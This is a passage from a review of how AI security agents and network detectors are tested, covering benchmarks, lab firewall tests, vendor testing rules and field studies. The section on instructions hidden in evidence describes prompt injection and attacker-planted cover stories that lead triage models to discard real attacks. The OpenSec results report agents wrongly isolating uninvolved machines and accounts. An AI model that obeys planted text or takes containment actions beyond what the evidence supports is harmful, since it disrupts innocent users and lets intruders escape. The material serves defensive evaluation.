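| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4 | 39.3 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | 77.2 | 91.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6 | 19.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1 | 18.9 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9 | 62.1 | 81.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to any logs. The competition dates from 2017, so the answers may well be in the training data, which is another form of leakage. Fable 5 scored lower, but its score is better evidence of investigative skill because it could answer so little without the logs.

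The questions also help the agent, which received findings from earlier questions in 23 of the 31 cases. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such help when they built SIABench from 25 training exercises and 135 alerts. The question "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" reveals that there was a scan, so they first asked whether there was any evidence of one. They also renamed files, removed company names that might trigger a memorised answer, and ran a further test on exercises published after the models' training data ended.

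*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives an agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, without any questions to answer, and the agent has to find the time of every malicious event. A simulator builds each database from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times shifted and the names changed. To pass, a model must find at least half of the events in every category of attacker behaviour. None of five models passed in April 2026, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of malicious events on average. TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense Out-of-the-Box* (2026), a reposted press release about what appears to be the same benchmark, reports that the model found 46% of the "attack evidence". The two figures presumably measure different things, so a standard would have to specify which one it uses.

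The difference between Opus 4.6 and 4.8 probably explains little of the gap between 3.8% and 93.9%. A guided question reveals that an attack happened and roughly what to look for. Scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that an agent can find intruders a hospital hasn't noticed.

### Closing and escalating alerts

Triage lies between these extremes, because the agent starts with an alert but doesn't know whether it is real. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, built by replaying a four-day recording of an enterprise network into a SIEM, a system that collects security logs and lets analysts search them. The paper tests five common agent designs on 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from attacks. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack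 alerts.

The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents treated empty search results as evidence that there was no attack. An agent that alternated between searching and reasoning closed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records, but 98.6% when none did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, usually without retrieving anything new.

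Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, in which one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and had an F1 of 0.958, compared with 0.744 for the best of the five earlier designs.

However, most of the attack alerts in the sample are easy to identify. Two of the SIEM's rules, both about failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. Arp and colleagues exposed a similar weakness when their packet-counting rule outperformed Kitsune. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts that came from other rules. On a second recording with more varied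 attacks, it caught 19 of 20.

The debate between agents may also matter less than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the improvement over the earlier designs may come from AIDA's instructions, which the researchers had refined on other alerts from the same recording.

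Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a language model that triaged alerts in a simulated company before analysts saw them. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. At those rates, the 10,099 daily alerts in the earlier example would shrink to about 1,000 false alarms and 55 to 68 real attacks.

### Judging the whole investigation

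Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that evaluators should judge an agent's whole trajectory, meaning everything it did between receiving a task and stopping. They write a trajectory as

τ = ((*s*₀, *a*₀, *m*₀), …, (*s*_T, *a*_T, *m*_T))

where *s* is the state of the agent and its surroundings at each step, *a* is the action it takes, and *m* is a record of details such as the tool it used and the source of its evidence. Two trajectories can end in the same verdict even though one agent checked the backup schedule and the other guessed.

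Mirto and colleagues base their case on five ways in which agents differ from the software that traditional tests assume. An agent can act differently from the same starting point. Faults often arise when parts that work well separately interact. Requirements such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to state completely, and the agent's surroundings can't be fully reproduced in a laboratory. A test result also becomes outdated as the agent's memory, tools and workflows change. They acknowledge that some of this is familiar from concurrent software and physical control systems, but they consider three things new or much worse in agents: an open-ended choice of actions, tools whose behaviour is defined only by loose natural-language descriptions, and memory that makes behaviour depend on the past.

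A survey of 262 papers supports the argument, but it counts papers and doesn't assess their quality. The transcripts from ALERT-BENCH are more direct evidence, because they show a fault that a list of verdicts would have hidden, which is treating a search with no results as reassurance.

Mirto and colleagues would still use the classical methods for the parts they suit. At the hospital, an engineer could use component tests to check that the log-search tool returns the right records, and contract tests to check that the agent and the tool use the same request format. Hazard analysis would cover single actions such as disconnecting a computer. The engineer could inject a fault by making a search time out, then see if the agent treats the failure as an empty result. Change control would require new tests whenever the model or a tool changes.

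### One alert, five checks

One of Tsegai and colleagues' alerts shows what judging a trajectory involves. It concerned harmless activity by a user who logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one address inside the network.

The first thing to check is the verdict. AIDA's first agent classified the logins as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The second agent challenged this, and the third correctly closed the alert. A test of the final verdict alone would record a pass and miss the first agent's high-confidence error.

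Next, the evaluator has to confirm that each cited record exists and supports the conclusion. In the first agent's analysis, the logins looked like the work of a script because they were too close together for a person. The log confirms the timing, but a mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The final decision cited the absence of failed logins and of any activity linking the account to an attack.

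The third check covers the agent's queries, because finding no failed logins is evidence only if the agent looked in the right place. The evaluator needs to know whether the agent searched for failed logins, over what period and under which user name. The evaluator could use a metamorphic test, adding a burst of failed logins from abroad shortly before the seven successful ones and running the alert again. If the agent still closed the alert, it probably never looked for failed logins.

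The fourth check is consistency, which takes repeated runs. If an agent gives the right verdict on an alert in all 20 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its error rate on that alert is below 14%, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 runs. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert investigated, 300 runs on one alert would cost $33, so a standard would probably require a few runs on many alerts and many runs on a few. Tsegai and colleagues ran each design once per alert, but *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined variation between runs for agents that write detection rules. It scored both the finished rule and the steps towards it.

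Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. One of the five earlier designs took a majority vote over three investigations and still missed 54.2% of attack alerts. Results can also change while the model's name stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% in Kassianik and colleagues' first set of runs and 78.8% in a later one. OpenAI had changed the account's verification status in between, but the researchers couldn't tell whether that caused the drop. A test report should therefore give the dates of the runs and the type of account as well as the model's name.

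The last step is to check how much harm a mistake could cause. If the agent had been able to reset accounts and had acted on its first verdict, a hospital employee would have lost access to email, perhaps during a shift. Wrongly closing a real alert could be worse, because people may never look at it again.

### Agents that take action

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures how often agents act wrongly. In its simulation, another language model plays an attacker who steals a password and then works towards stealing data. The agent can isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. The score depends on the agent's actions, not on any claims in its report.

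| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions taken after checking the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

The last column gives the share of containment actions that the agent took after checking trusted evidence about the target. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often contained uninvolved machines or accounts too. Newer models have since replaced these four. Each figure covers 40 episodes, all of which contained an attack, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would disrupt the hospital when there was no attack.

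Barnes also combined the results into a single reward, and DeepSeek 3.2 scored highest despite taking wrong actions in 65% of episodes. The reward limits the penalty for wrong actions and doesn't penalise a failure to contain the attacker. A standard should require testers to report missed attacks and wrong actions separately, since a single score can hide either.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

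An investigating agent has to read text that attackers wrote, such as emails, file names and web requests. Attackers can put instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. Barnes tested three kinds. Models obeyed crude injections, which openly told the agent to ignore its orders, in 0% to 7% of cases. Injections written to look like part of normal security work succeeded in 15% to 25% of cases, and complex or multilingual ones in 0% to 10%. Even if all 40 episodes had contained a given kind, a measured rate of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

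The measure counts a violation when the agent's action names something, such as a computer or a domain, that appeared only in the planted text. It would therefore miss an instruction that persuaded the agent to do nothing, which is the more useful outcome for an intruder. Canale tested this with cover stories, innocent explanations written into fields that an attacker controls. The cover stories made the triage model discard more attacks than it did without them. A cover story need not contain any instruction, so a filter that looks only for commands could let it through.

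Canale's simulator can produce two versions of the same period that differ only in the added text. An evaluator can run an agent on both and attribute a rise in missed attacks to the text, given enough runs to rule out ordinary variation.

Canale also tried limiting what the model may decide. One rule let the model close an alert only when its confidence was high and the alert's risk score was below a limit. This recovered a third of the lost attacks, but cover stories adapted to the rule still worked. A stricter rule sent high-risk alerts directly to analysts, bypassing the model. With Gemini 4 making the remaining decisions, an adaptive attacker failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted, though a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate for the attacker of up to about 35%. Most of the protection came from the fixed rules, since 80% of the detected attacks would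 have reached analysts regardless of the model's output.

### Simulated networks and live ones

Researchers have tested autonomous defenders in simulated networks for longer than they have tested language-model agents. CybORG, released in 2020, is a simulator in which attacking and defending programs compete, and the CAGE challenges are public contests built on it. In the second challenge, a defender loses points while the attacker controls machines and each time it restores a machine, because restoring interrupts the people using it. Many entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. This needs a simulator because practising on a real network could disconnect computers that people rely on.

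In a simulator, researchers can easily repeat an experiment and see exactly what the attacker did. But a defender can overfit to the simulated attacker's habits, just as a classifier can memorise a recorded campaign. Mirto and colleagues found that 175 of the 262 papers in their survey used simulated environments and 54 used real ones.

Canale's results show how much performance can change outside the simulator. The simulated company has 200 employees and 35 log sources, with complete records linking each person to their devices and accounts. The full system with Gemini 4 caught 61% of attacks there, at 5.8 false alarms a day. In three new simulated periods it caught 57%, though the model discarded four attacks. It caught only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include intrusions staged by a team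 of testers, Canale's detection pipelines found the testers' activity only once at no more than ten false alarms a day.

The Los Alamos data contain only one type of log and lack the linking records, so missing information may explain much of that failure. Many organisations also have incomplete logs, so the simulated results are a best case, as Canale acknowledges. An evaluator could remove log sources from the simulation one at a time to find out which ones the agent depends on.

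A simulation's realism can also affect how often an agent acts. During development, Barnes noticed that models took fewer containment actions when the simulated evidence lacked realistic details about its origin. An agent tested in a crude simulation could therefore take fewer of these actions than it would on a live network.

The hospital could narrow the gap by connecting the agent to live logs and recording the actions it proposes without carrying them out. It could then count how many harmless machines the agent would have disconnected in a month. The hospital would still need a simulator or an isolated copy of its network to find out how an attacker responds to being blocked and what else stops working when a server goes offline.

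## Independent tests of complete security products

Few hospitals could build such a test network, and most buy a finished product, such as a firewall that combines signatures, lists of hostile addresses and a learned detector. Outside laboratories test these products by running attacks through the sensor, the detection software and the blocking mechanism together, which can expose faults that a test on ready-made features would miss. However, a good overall result doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

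### How a laboratory tests a product

The laboratory places the product between two groups of machines, one simulating the organisation's computers and the other simulating servers on the internet. Ordinary traffic runs between them while the laboratory sends attacks. For each attack, testers record whether the product raised an alert and whether it blocked the attack. They also count false alarms and measure throughput, the amount of traffic the product can inspect each second. Each figure means little without the others, because a firewall could stop most attacks by also blocking a lot of legitimate traffic, or keep up with a busy network by inspecting less of the traffic.

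A laboratory can replay thousands of prepared attacks in the same form against every product. Some laboratories instead employ people to break in step by step. These testers carry out far fewer attacks, but they can change their approach when the product blocks them.

In November 2025, NSS Labs (2025) published replay tests of seven enterprise firewalls for the non-profit CyberRatings.org. The tests used 3,326 exploits (attacks on specific software flaws), 11,311 malware samples and 5,752 evasions (ways of disguising an attack). Security effectiveness ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products*, the tests exposed weaknesses against evasions at the level of packets and connections. For example, an intruder might split an attack into oddly ordered packets that the firewall reassembles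 wrongly. Vikram Phatak, the head of CyberRatings, pointed out that a near-perfect detection engine doesn't help if attackers can bypass it. A classifier that scores very well on recorded flows could therefore miss an attack because the firewall never passes it on in a form the classifier recognises.

Twenty days after the first results, NSS Labs (2025) announced that firewalls from Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had moved from "Caution" to "Recommended" because both companies had sent in new versions. According to the press release, *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results*, the retest used the original data sets. It is therefore good evidence that the known evasions no longer work, but weaker evidence about evasions the vendors had not seen.

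### RFC 9411 and what it fixes

*Benchmarking Methodology for Network Security Device Performance* (Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman, 2023), known as RFC 9411, sets out a common method for testing firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, which block attacks as well as detecting them. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops the internet's protocols, and replaced a method from 2003. It is an informational document, not a formal internet standard.

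The method described by Balarajah and colleagues is mainly for measuring speed. Test equipment imitates clients and servers, raises the traffic to a target level, and holds it there for at least five minutes while taking measurements. A throughput result counts only if fewer than one transaction in 100,000 fails. Balarajah and colleagues also recommend running attacks beforehand to confirm that the device's security features are working. Much of the method consists of rules about what testers must keep constant or disclose.

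| Part of the test | What RFC 9411 fixes | What the tester decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | The report must give each application's share, the encrypted share and the object sizes | Which applications to include |
| Attacks | At least 500 published flaws of high severity, none more than ten years old | Which flaws |
| Configuration | The same settings in all tests, with a published summary and a reason for any recommended feature left off | Settings that match a real or typical installation |
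| Results | The number and percentage of attacks blocked, and the effect on ordinary traffic | Whether to list the attacks that got through |

Two laboratories can follow these rules with different traffic and measure different speeds, but a reader can see why. The hospital could also ask for a traffic mix with many large scanner images. The recordings discussed earlier often lack this information. A standard for AI detectors could copy the reporting rules almost unchanged.

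The device must not raise any false alarms on the background traffic during the attack test. That traffic runs at 45% of the device's maximum for unencrypted web traffic plus 45% of its maximum for encrypted web traffic. If both maximums are 10 gigabits a second and every web object is 64 kilobytes, about 17,000 objects pass each second. Sending 500 attacks at the recommended ten a second takes 50 seconds, during which the device inspects about 860,000 objects. If these were independent, a test with no false alarms would show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about one in 290,000. However, the simulated clients all perform the same actions and differ only in their addresses and the servers they contact. The result therefore gives the hospital little information about false alarms from backups, scanners or staff with unusual habits.

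### The instruction to switch learning off

RFC 9411's speed tests are not intended for devices that "rely on machine learning or behavioral analysis", and testers should disable such features. RFC 9411 also requires the same configuration for the speed tests and the attack test, so a laboratory that follows both rules would also run the attack test with the learned detector off. If customers normally leave the detector on, this conflicts with the RFC's rule that testers enable the features customers would use.

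The likely reason for the exclusion is that artificial traffic is a poor test of behavioural detectors. A detector that learns an organisation's habits may need days of varied activity, but the test would give it minutes of identical requests. It might treat thousands of clients acting in unison as an attack, or learn that such behaviour is normal. Either way, the measurement would depend more on the test equipment than on the detector.

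The exclusion keeps the speed results repeatable, but it also means they omit any slowdown from running the model. If the hospital's firewall inspects 10 gigabits a second with the learned detector off and 6 with it on, the published figure would be 10. RFC 9411 also requires testers to disable "fail-open" behaviour, in which an overloaded device lets traffic through without inspecting it. This prevents a device from gaining speed by skipping inspection, but a hospital that leaves fail-open on still wouldn't know when its firewall stops inspecting.

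NetSecOPEN, a non-profit group of vendors and laboratories, built a certification programme on this method. In *NetSecOPEN Certification Program*, EANTC, a German laboratory accredited to run the tests, describes certificates for both performance and security effectiveness. According to VIAVI's *Benchmarking Network Security Device Performance with Open Standards*, the programme adds malware, evasion techniques and industry-specific traffic mixes to the RFC 9411 tests.

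The programme also tries to stop vendors from preparing for every attack. SonicWall, a firewall maker, reports that the 2020 test used 465 public and private flaws and that vendors did not know the private ones in advance. Its firewall blocked all the private ones. Signatures match only known attacks, so the share of private flaws blocked is better evidence about a learned detector than the overall share, provided the detector was switched on.

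At UNH-IOL, a laboratory at the University of New Hampshire, a vendor reserves a test and works closely with laboratory staff to set up its device (UNH-IOL, 2021). The vendor may then submit the results for certification. Vendors with poor results have little reason to submit them, so the published certificates probably represent the better performers. SonicWall says its firewall was the only one to score 100% in every threat category in the 2025 tests, which suggests that certified products still differ.

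### Rules for testers and vendors

Vendors have commercial reasons to influence tests, and laboratories often depend on them for money and access. UNH-IOL (2022) writes that cost and complexity led many organisations to stop testing, while distrust of "pay-to-play" schemes damaged the credibility of some that remained. SE Labs, a British laboratory, said when it joined NetSecOPEN that very few companies test network security products.

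The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) addresses the relationship between security vendors and the laboratories that test their products. Its members include both, and people from both sides wrote its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019). The 2019 version requires a laboratory to announce its test plan at least five business days before a public test and to explain how it chooses samples, how it scores products, who pays for the test and what other services it sells. A vendor may ask to be left out, but the laboratory can include its product anyway.

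Vendors that accept "participant" status may check how the laboratory configured their product and publish comments on the results. In return, they must disclose any difference between the product under test and the one customers receive. This rule is aimed at what AMTSO calls a "golden sample", a version built to do especially well in a test. The standard also forbids vendors to change a product during a test specifically to affect the result, though routine updates may continue.

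That boundary is hard to enforce for a learned detector. During the test, a vendor could retrain its model on new attacks seen across all its customers, including some that resemble the test attacks. This would count as an ordinary improvement under the standard, even if the vendor had given those attacks more weight because it recognised them. An evaluator could limit the problem by recording the model version before and after the test and running a few fresh attacks at the end.

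AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) covers a test of eight products that protect Windows computers. AMTSO applied version 1.3 of the standard and confirmed that the test complied. The laboratory MRG Effitas announced the test on 20 May and began it on 26 May. That is less than five business days' notice, so version 1.3 presumably has a different rule. Two vendors took on the duties of participants, but the makers of the other six products did not.

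Confirmation means the laboratory followed a fair procedure. The standard explicitly does not assure accurate results, and it specifies no required attacks, traffic or pass marks. It therefore complements RFC 9411, which has detailed technical rules but few about vendors' conduct. Both organisations offer little guidance on AI that defends networks. AMTSO's *Documents* page lists its guidelines for network-based products in the archive, dated 2009.

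### MITRE's evaluations and the vendors that left

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, testers imitate a known hacking group and carry out its attack in small steps while a product monitors the activity. For each step, MITRE records whether the product raised an alert and how much detail the alert gave. Sophos, a participating vendor, lists the levels used in the 2025 round. "None" means the step succeeded without an alert. A "general" alert only marks the activity as suspicious, a "tactic" alert identifies the attacker's aim, and a "technique" alert identifies the method. In the 2024 round, MITRE also tested whether products could block attacks, using short sequences of techniques that attackers often use together after breaking in.

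This is more useful to analysts than a count of blocked exploits, because it shows at what point they would have learned of an attack. But the sample is small. One 2025 scenario had 28 sub-steps on Windows computers, and Sophos advertised 100% detection, with 25 sub-steps detected at the highest level. These sub-steps belong to a single attack, like the flows of one recorded campaign, so the result is closer to one observation than to 28.

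False alarms have been a weakness of some products. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that William Booth, who manages the evaluations, said after the 2024 round that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Their products did worse than chance at separating the test's attacks from its benign activity, since a product that raised alerts at random would have equal rates. For 2025, MITRE changed the scoring to favour alerts that give analysts reliable, useful context.

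Participation fell from 30 vendors in the 2023 enterprise round to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 test.

Palo Alto Networks said it wanted its engineering and testing staff to work on new features, and that it would continue with other outside tests. It also said its product had detected 100% of techniques in the two previous rounds. A company with that record can gain little from another round and could lose a useful advertising claim. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the analyst firm Forrester, likewise concludes that some vendors put their own product work first, and that market conditions were probably another cause.

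MITRE accepted part of the blame. Its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Poireault's magazine that the team makes the test harder each year to push the industry forward, and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". He also described the test as a chance for vendors to upgrade their products as they prepare for it. Those upgrades can help customers, but they make the score a poor estimate of how the product would have performed without warning. TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025) criticises the process for sometimes encouraging "teaching to the test", though it considers the 2025 attacks more realistic.

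The withdrawals make scores from different years hard to compare. If the vendors that expected to do badly left, the average score would rise without any product improving. A harder test yields better evidence, but fewer companies want to take it, so a voluntary test can become so hard that too few companies take part for it to continue.

MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 and promised closer dialogue with vendors in that year's enterprise round. The security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations. As of early December 2026, the latest published enterprise results appear to be from 2025.

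### Two proposals for better tests

SE Labs announced a testing programme called PIVOT on 15 September 2026. Its hackers had been imitating state-backed groups and criminal gangs since July, and testing was due to end in October. According to Poireault, the confirmed participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, all of which have taken MITRE's test before. So at least one company that left MITRE's evaluation has agreed to another demanding test.

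PIVOT follows each attack from start to finish. Its results should distinguish products that stopped an intruder early from those that raised an alert while the intruder carried on. This difference matters to a hospital with few analysts, which may not be able to respond to an alert in time. The analyst firms Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027. Vendors can also use the findings to fix gaps. Many will have changed their products by the publication date, so the results will describe versions that some customers no longer run.

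Cisco, which sells firewalls, has proposed testing without such long gaps. In *The times, they are a-changing*, a post from Cisco's threat research group Talos, Liles (2026) argues that AI agents are making attacks cheaper and giving defenders less time to react. Liles, whose name also appears among the contributors to RFC 9411, calls for "continuous independent assurance". This would combine adaptive tests with reproducible evidence, and would measure how well products work in realistic customer networks, whether fixes work and how fast defences contain an attack. Liles acknowledges that researchers still have to establish what works and what it would cost to maintain.

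This is the position of a vendor, Cisco, which would have an interest in who ran the tests and how. It is also difficult to make a test both adaptive and repeatable. If the attacker changes its method in response to each product, the products face different attacks and their scores are not directly comparable. A laboratory could run a fixed set of attacks to compare products and an adaptive set to find weaknesses, and publish the full record of each adaptive attack so that others can replay it. Continuous testing would also help with products that change after purchase (see the next section).

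### Finding out what the AI contributed

In June 2026, NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026) gave a network security service a score of 98.85%. A signature, a list of bad addresses, a learned model or some combination of these may have stopped any given attack, and the total doesn't show which. This may not matter to buyers who only want protection, but a standard for AI needs to identify the model's contribution. A vendor may later replace the model or sell it in another product, and the old total would not apply in either case.

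Laboratories have started to write methods for testing AI products, but most of these methods don't cover AI that protects networks. For example, NSS Labs released a methodology with eight dimensions in April 2026 for products that protect companies' own AI systems. IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an earlier white paper on the same subject.

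AMTSO adopted guidelines in September 2026 that have the same limited scope, but some of their methods would also work in other tests. In the June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), testers first run each attack without the security product to confirm that it works. If the AI model under attack refuses a harmful instruction by itself, the product gets no credit. Where outcomes vary, testers repeat the run and report how often each outcome occurred. Under the draft, products with equally good outcomes should get equal scores, whatever technique they use. That is fair to vendors, but a report that followed only this principle would omit information needed for a standard for components.

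The missing information would often be easy to obtain. Testers can follow RFC 9411's instruction to disable learned features only if they can switch them off, and a laboratory could use the same switch to run every test twice, with the features off and then on. Suppose it sends the hospital's firewall 500 published exploits and 100 private ones. With signatures alone, the firewall blocks 490 of the published exploits and 20 of the private ones. With the learned detector also on, it blocks 495 and 60. The overall score rises from 85% to 92.5%, but it doesn't show the more important result, which is that the detector tripled the number of private exploits blocked and added almost nothing against published ones.

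The laboratory would also compare false alarms and throughput between the two runs, since the detector might have caught those 40 extra exploits by flagging all kinds of unusual traffic. Logs that record which component made each decision would help explain the difference. The detector's contribution would still be specific to this firewall. Another product with better signatures might already block most of the 40, and one that reassembled packets badly might not pass the exploits to the detector.

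## Evidence from systems in use

Laboratory tests can measure what a learned detector adds to a firewall, but not how many alarms one hospital's scanners and backups will trigger, or whether staff will still read those alarms six months later. Both the traffic and the product also change after installation. Evidence about all of this has to come from systems in use. That evidence is much weaker on missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and mostly unlabelled.

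### What analysts call a false alarm

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven such centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives. The 99% in the title is one analyst's figure, and the interviews suggest that most of these alarms were what analysts called benign triggers, where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate reason. For example, one shop set off an SQL injection alarm each time it sold a "drop table", a piece of furniture whose name is also a database command. Only two of the survey respondents used machine-learning tools, but a learned detector would have the same problem if it lacked the information that shows an activity is legitimate.

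Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted successful attacks, failed attacks and benign triggers among 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Rules generated the alerts, at 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of them, failed attacks at least 27%, and successful attacks 0.01%. That 0.01% was more than 10,000 alerts, but they came from very few attacks, and one compromised database server set off about 1,100 of them. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in the period, four of which its network alerts could not have revealed. Recall, counted by attack, was therefore at most 64%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 89%. The estimate is rough because even a large site recorded so few successful attacks in four years.

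When evaluators use analysts' verdicts as labels, the labels include the analysts' errors. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely justified their decisions correctly. If analysts made the same 17% of errors on the 10,099 daily alerts in the earlier example, they would label about 1,700 harmless alerts as attacks and 17 attacks as harmless.

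### A field study of AI-assisted triage

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university's operations centre. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts and built a language-model agent that searches logs, looks up addresses and drafts the report an analyst would otherwise write. It can read the centre's systems but can't change them. For the last four months, experienced analysts could use it on alerts they chose. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets in the study, and three of the six handled 100 of those tickets.

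The analysts hardly used the agent at first. It presented its search results as text, and they wanted proof that the results were real. After the developers added screenshots of the source pages, the analysts used the agent on 48% of the centre's tickets in the final four weeks. A test of the agent's accuracy would not have revealed that the analysts needed this proof.

Analysts kept some or all of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, but they kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. Much of the disagreement arose because the agent was more cautious than the analysts. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved one kind of encrypted tunnel that is normal on a network where students run their own devices, but the agent had no tool to look this up.

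These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because the analysts could see the agent's draft when they decided. The published counts imply that the analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts and closed those alerts. All 38 may have been harmless, but any attack the agent missed was probably among them, and nobody investigated them independently. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring other analysts to redo some tickets.

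The agent saved its main users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, but this estimate relies on the analysts' own guesses about how long manual work takes. One analyst's median time with the agent was 20.6 minutes, compared with a guess of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one done manually. The measured times include interruptions, and analysts may have chosen tickets that suited the agent. For a more reliable estimate, the centre would need to assign tickets at random and time both methods.

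One analyst eventually stopped working tickets without the agent. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that such reliance worries practitioners. The 25 interviewees described a shift in concern from false positives to attacks that analysts miss because they trust a language model too much. The same worry applies to older kinds of model. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. Such a rate can include only missed attacks that somebody later recognised.

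### Measuring drift

Drift is change over time in traffic or attacks that makes earlier training and test results less applicable. Buying a single new product can start it. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that a flood of unusual traffic had come from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to the security team.

The basic test is to train a detector on earlier traffic and run it on later traffic. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) uses about three million flows from each of January 2011, 2016 and 2021, all from a real link between Japan and the United States. It reports AUC, the probability that a model scores a random attack flow above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 2021 traffic, a random forest had an AUC of 0.90 when trained on other flows from that month, but 0.61 when trained on the 2011 traffic. A neural network's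 AUC fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79. Training the forest on the 2016 traffic apparently gave an even lower AUC, 0.55, so the age of the training data alone doesn't explain the forest's drop.

The labels in this test came from four older automated detectors. Schraven and colleagues counted every flow with any anomaly label as an attack, and their published scores imply that these flows made up 56% to 74% of the traffic. The models were therefore trained to reproduce the detectors' labels, and a change in how the detectors labelled traffic would look like drift.

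A drift test also needs a control. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses about a month of real provider traffic from 2016, split into half-week segments. One run tests a detector on each later segment in turn, while the control draws its training and test data from the whole period. The difference between their scores estimates the effect of drift, but that estimate could be too high if leakage raises the control's score.

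*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points to TESSERACT, a framework with a metric for performance over a whole period of use. If *f*₁ to *f*_N are the scores in *N* successive periods, the metric is the average height of the line that joins them:

AUT = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁) / 2, for *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 average 0.65. A detector that scored 0.65 every month would have the same average, so testers should publish the monthly scores too.

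Sometimes only the threshold is out of date. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on the first four days of CIC-IDS2017 and replayed Friday's traffic in order without adjusting anything. The models caught only 8% to 18% of attacks, yet two of the three had an AUC of about 0.85. Those two still ranked most attacks above benign flows, but the attacks' scores had fallen below the old threshold. Friday's attacks were also of different types, so this was partly a test on new attacks. A hospital could reset its threshold using recent traffic, which is nearly all benign, but it would need labelled attacks to measure the new recall.

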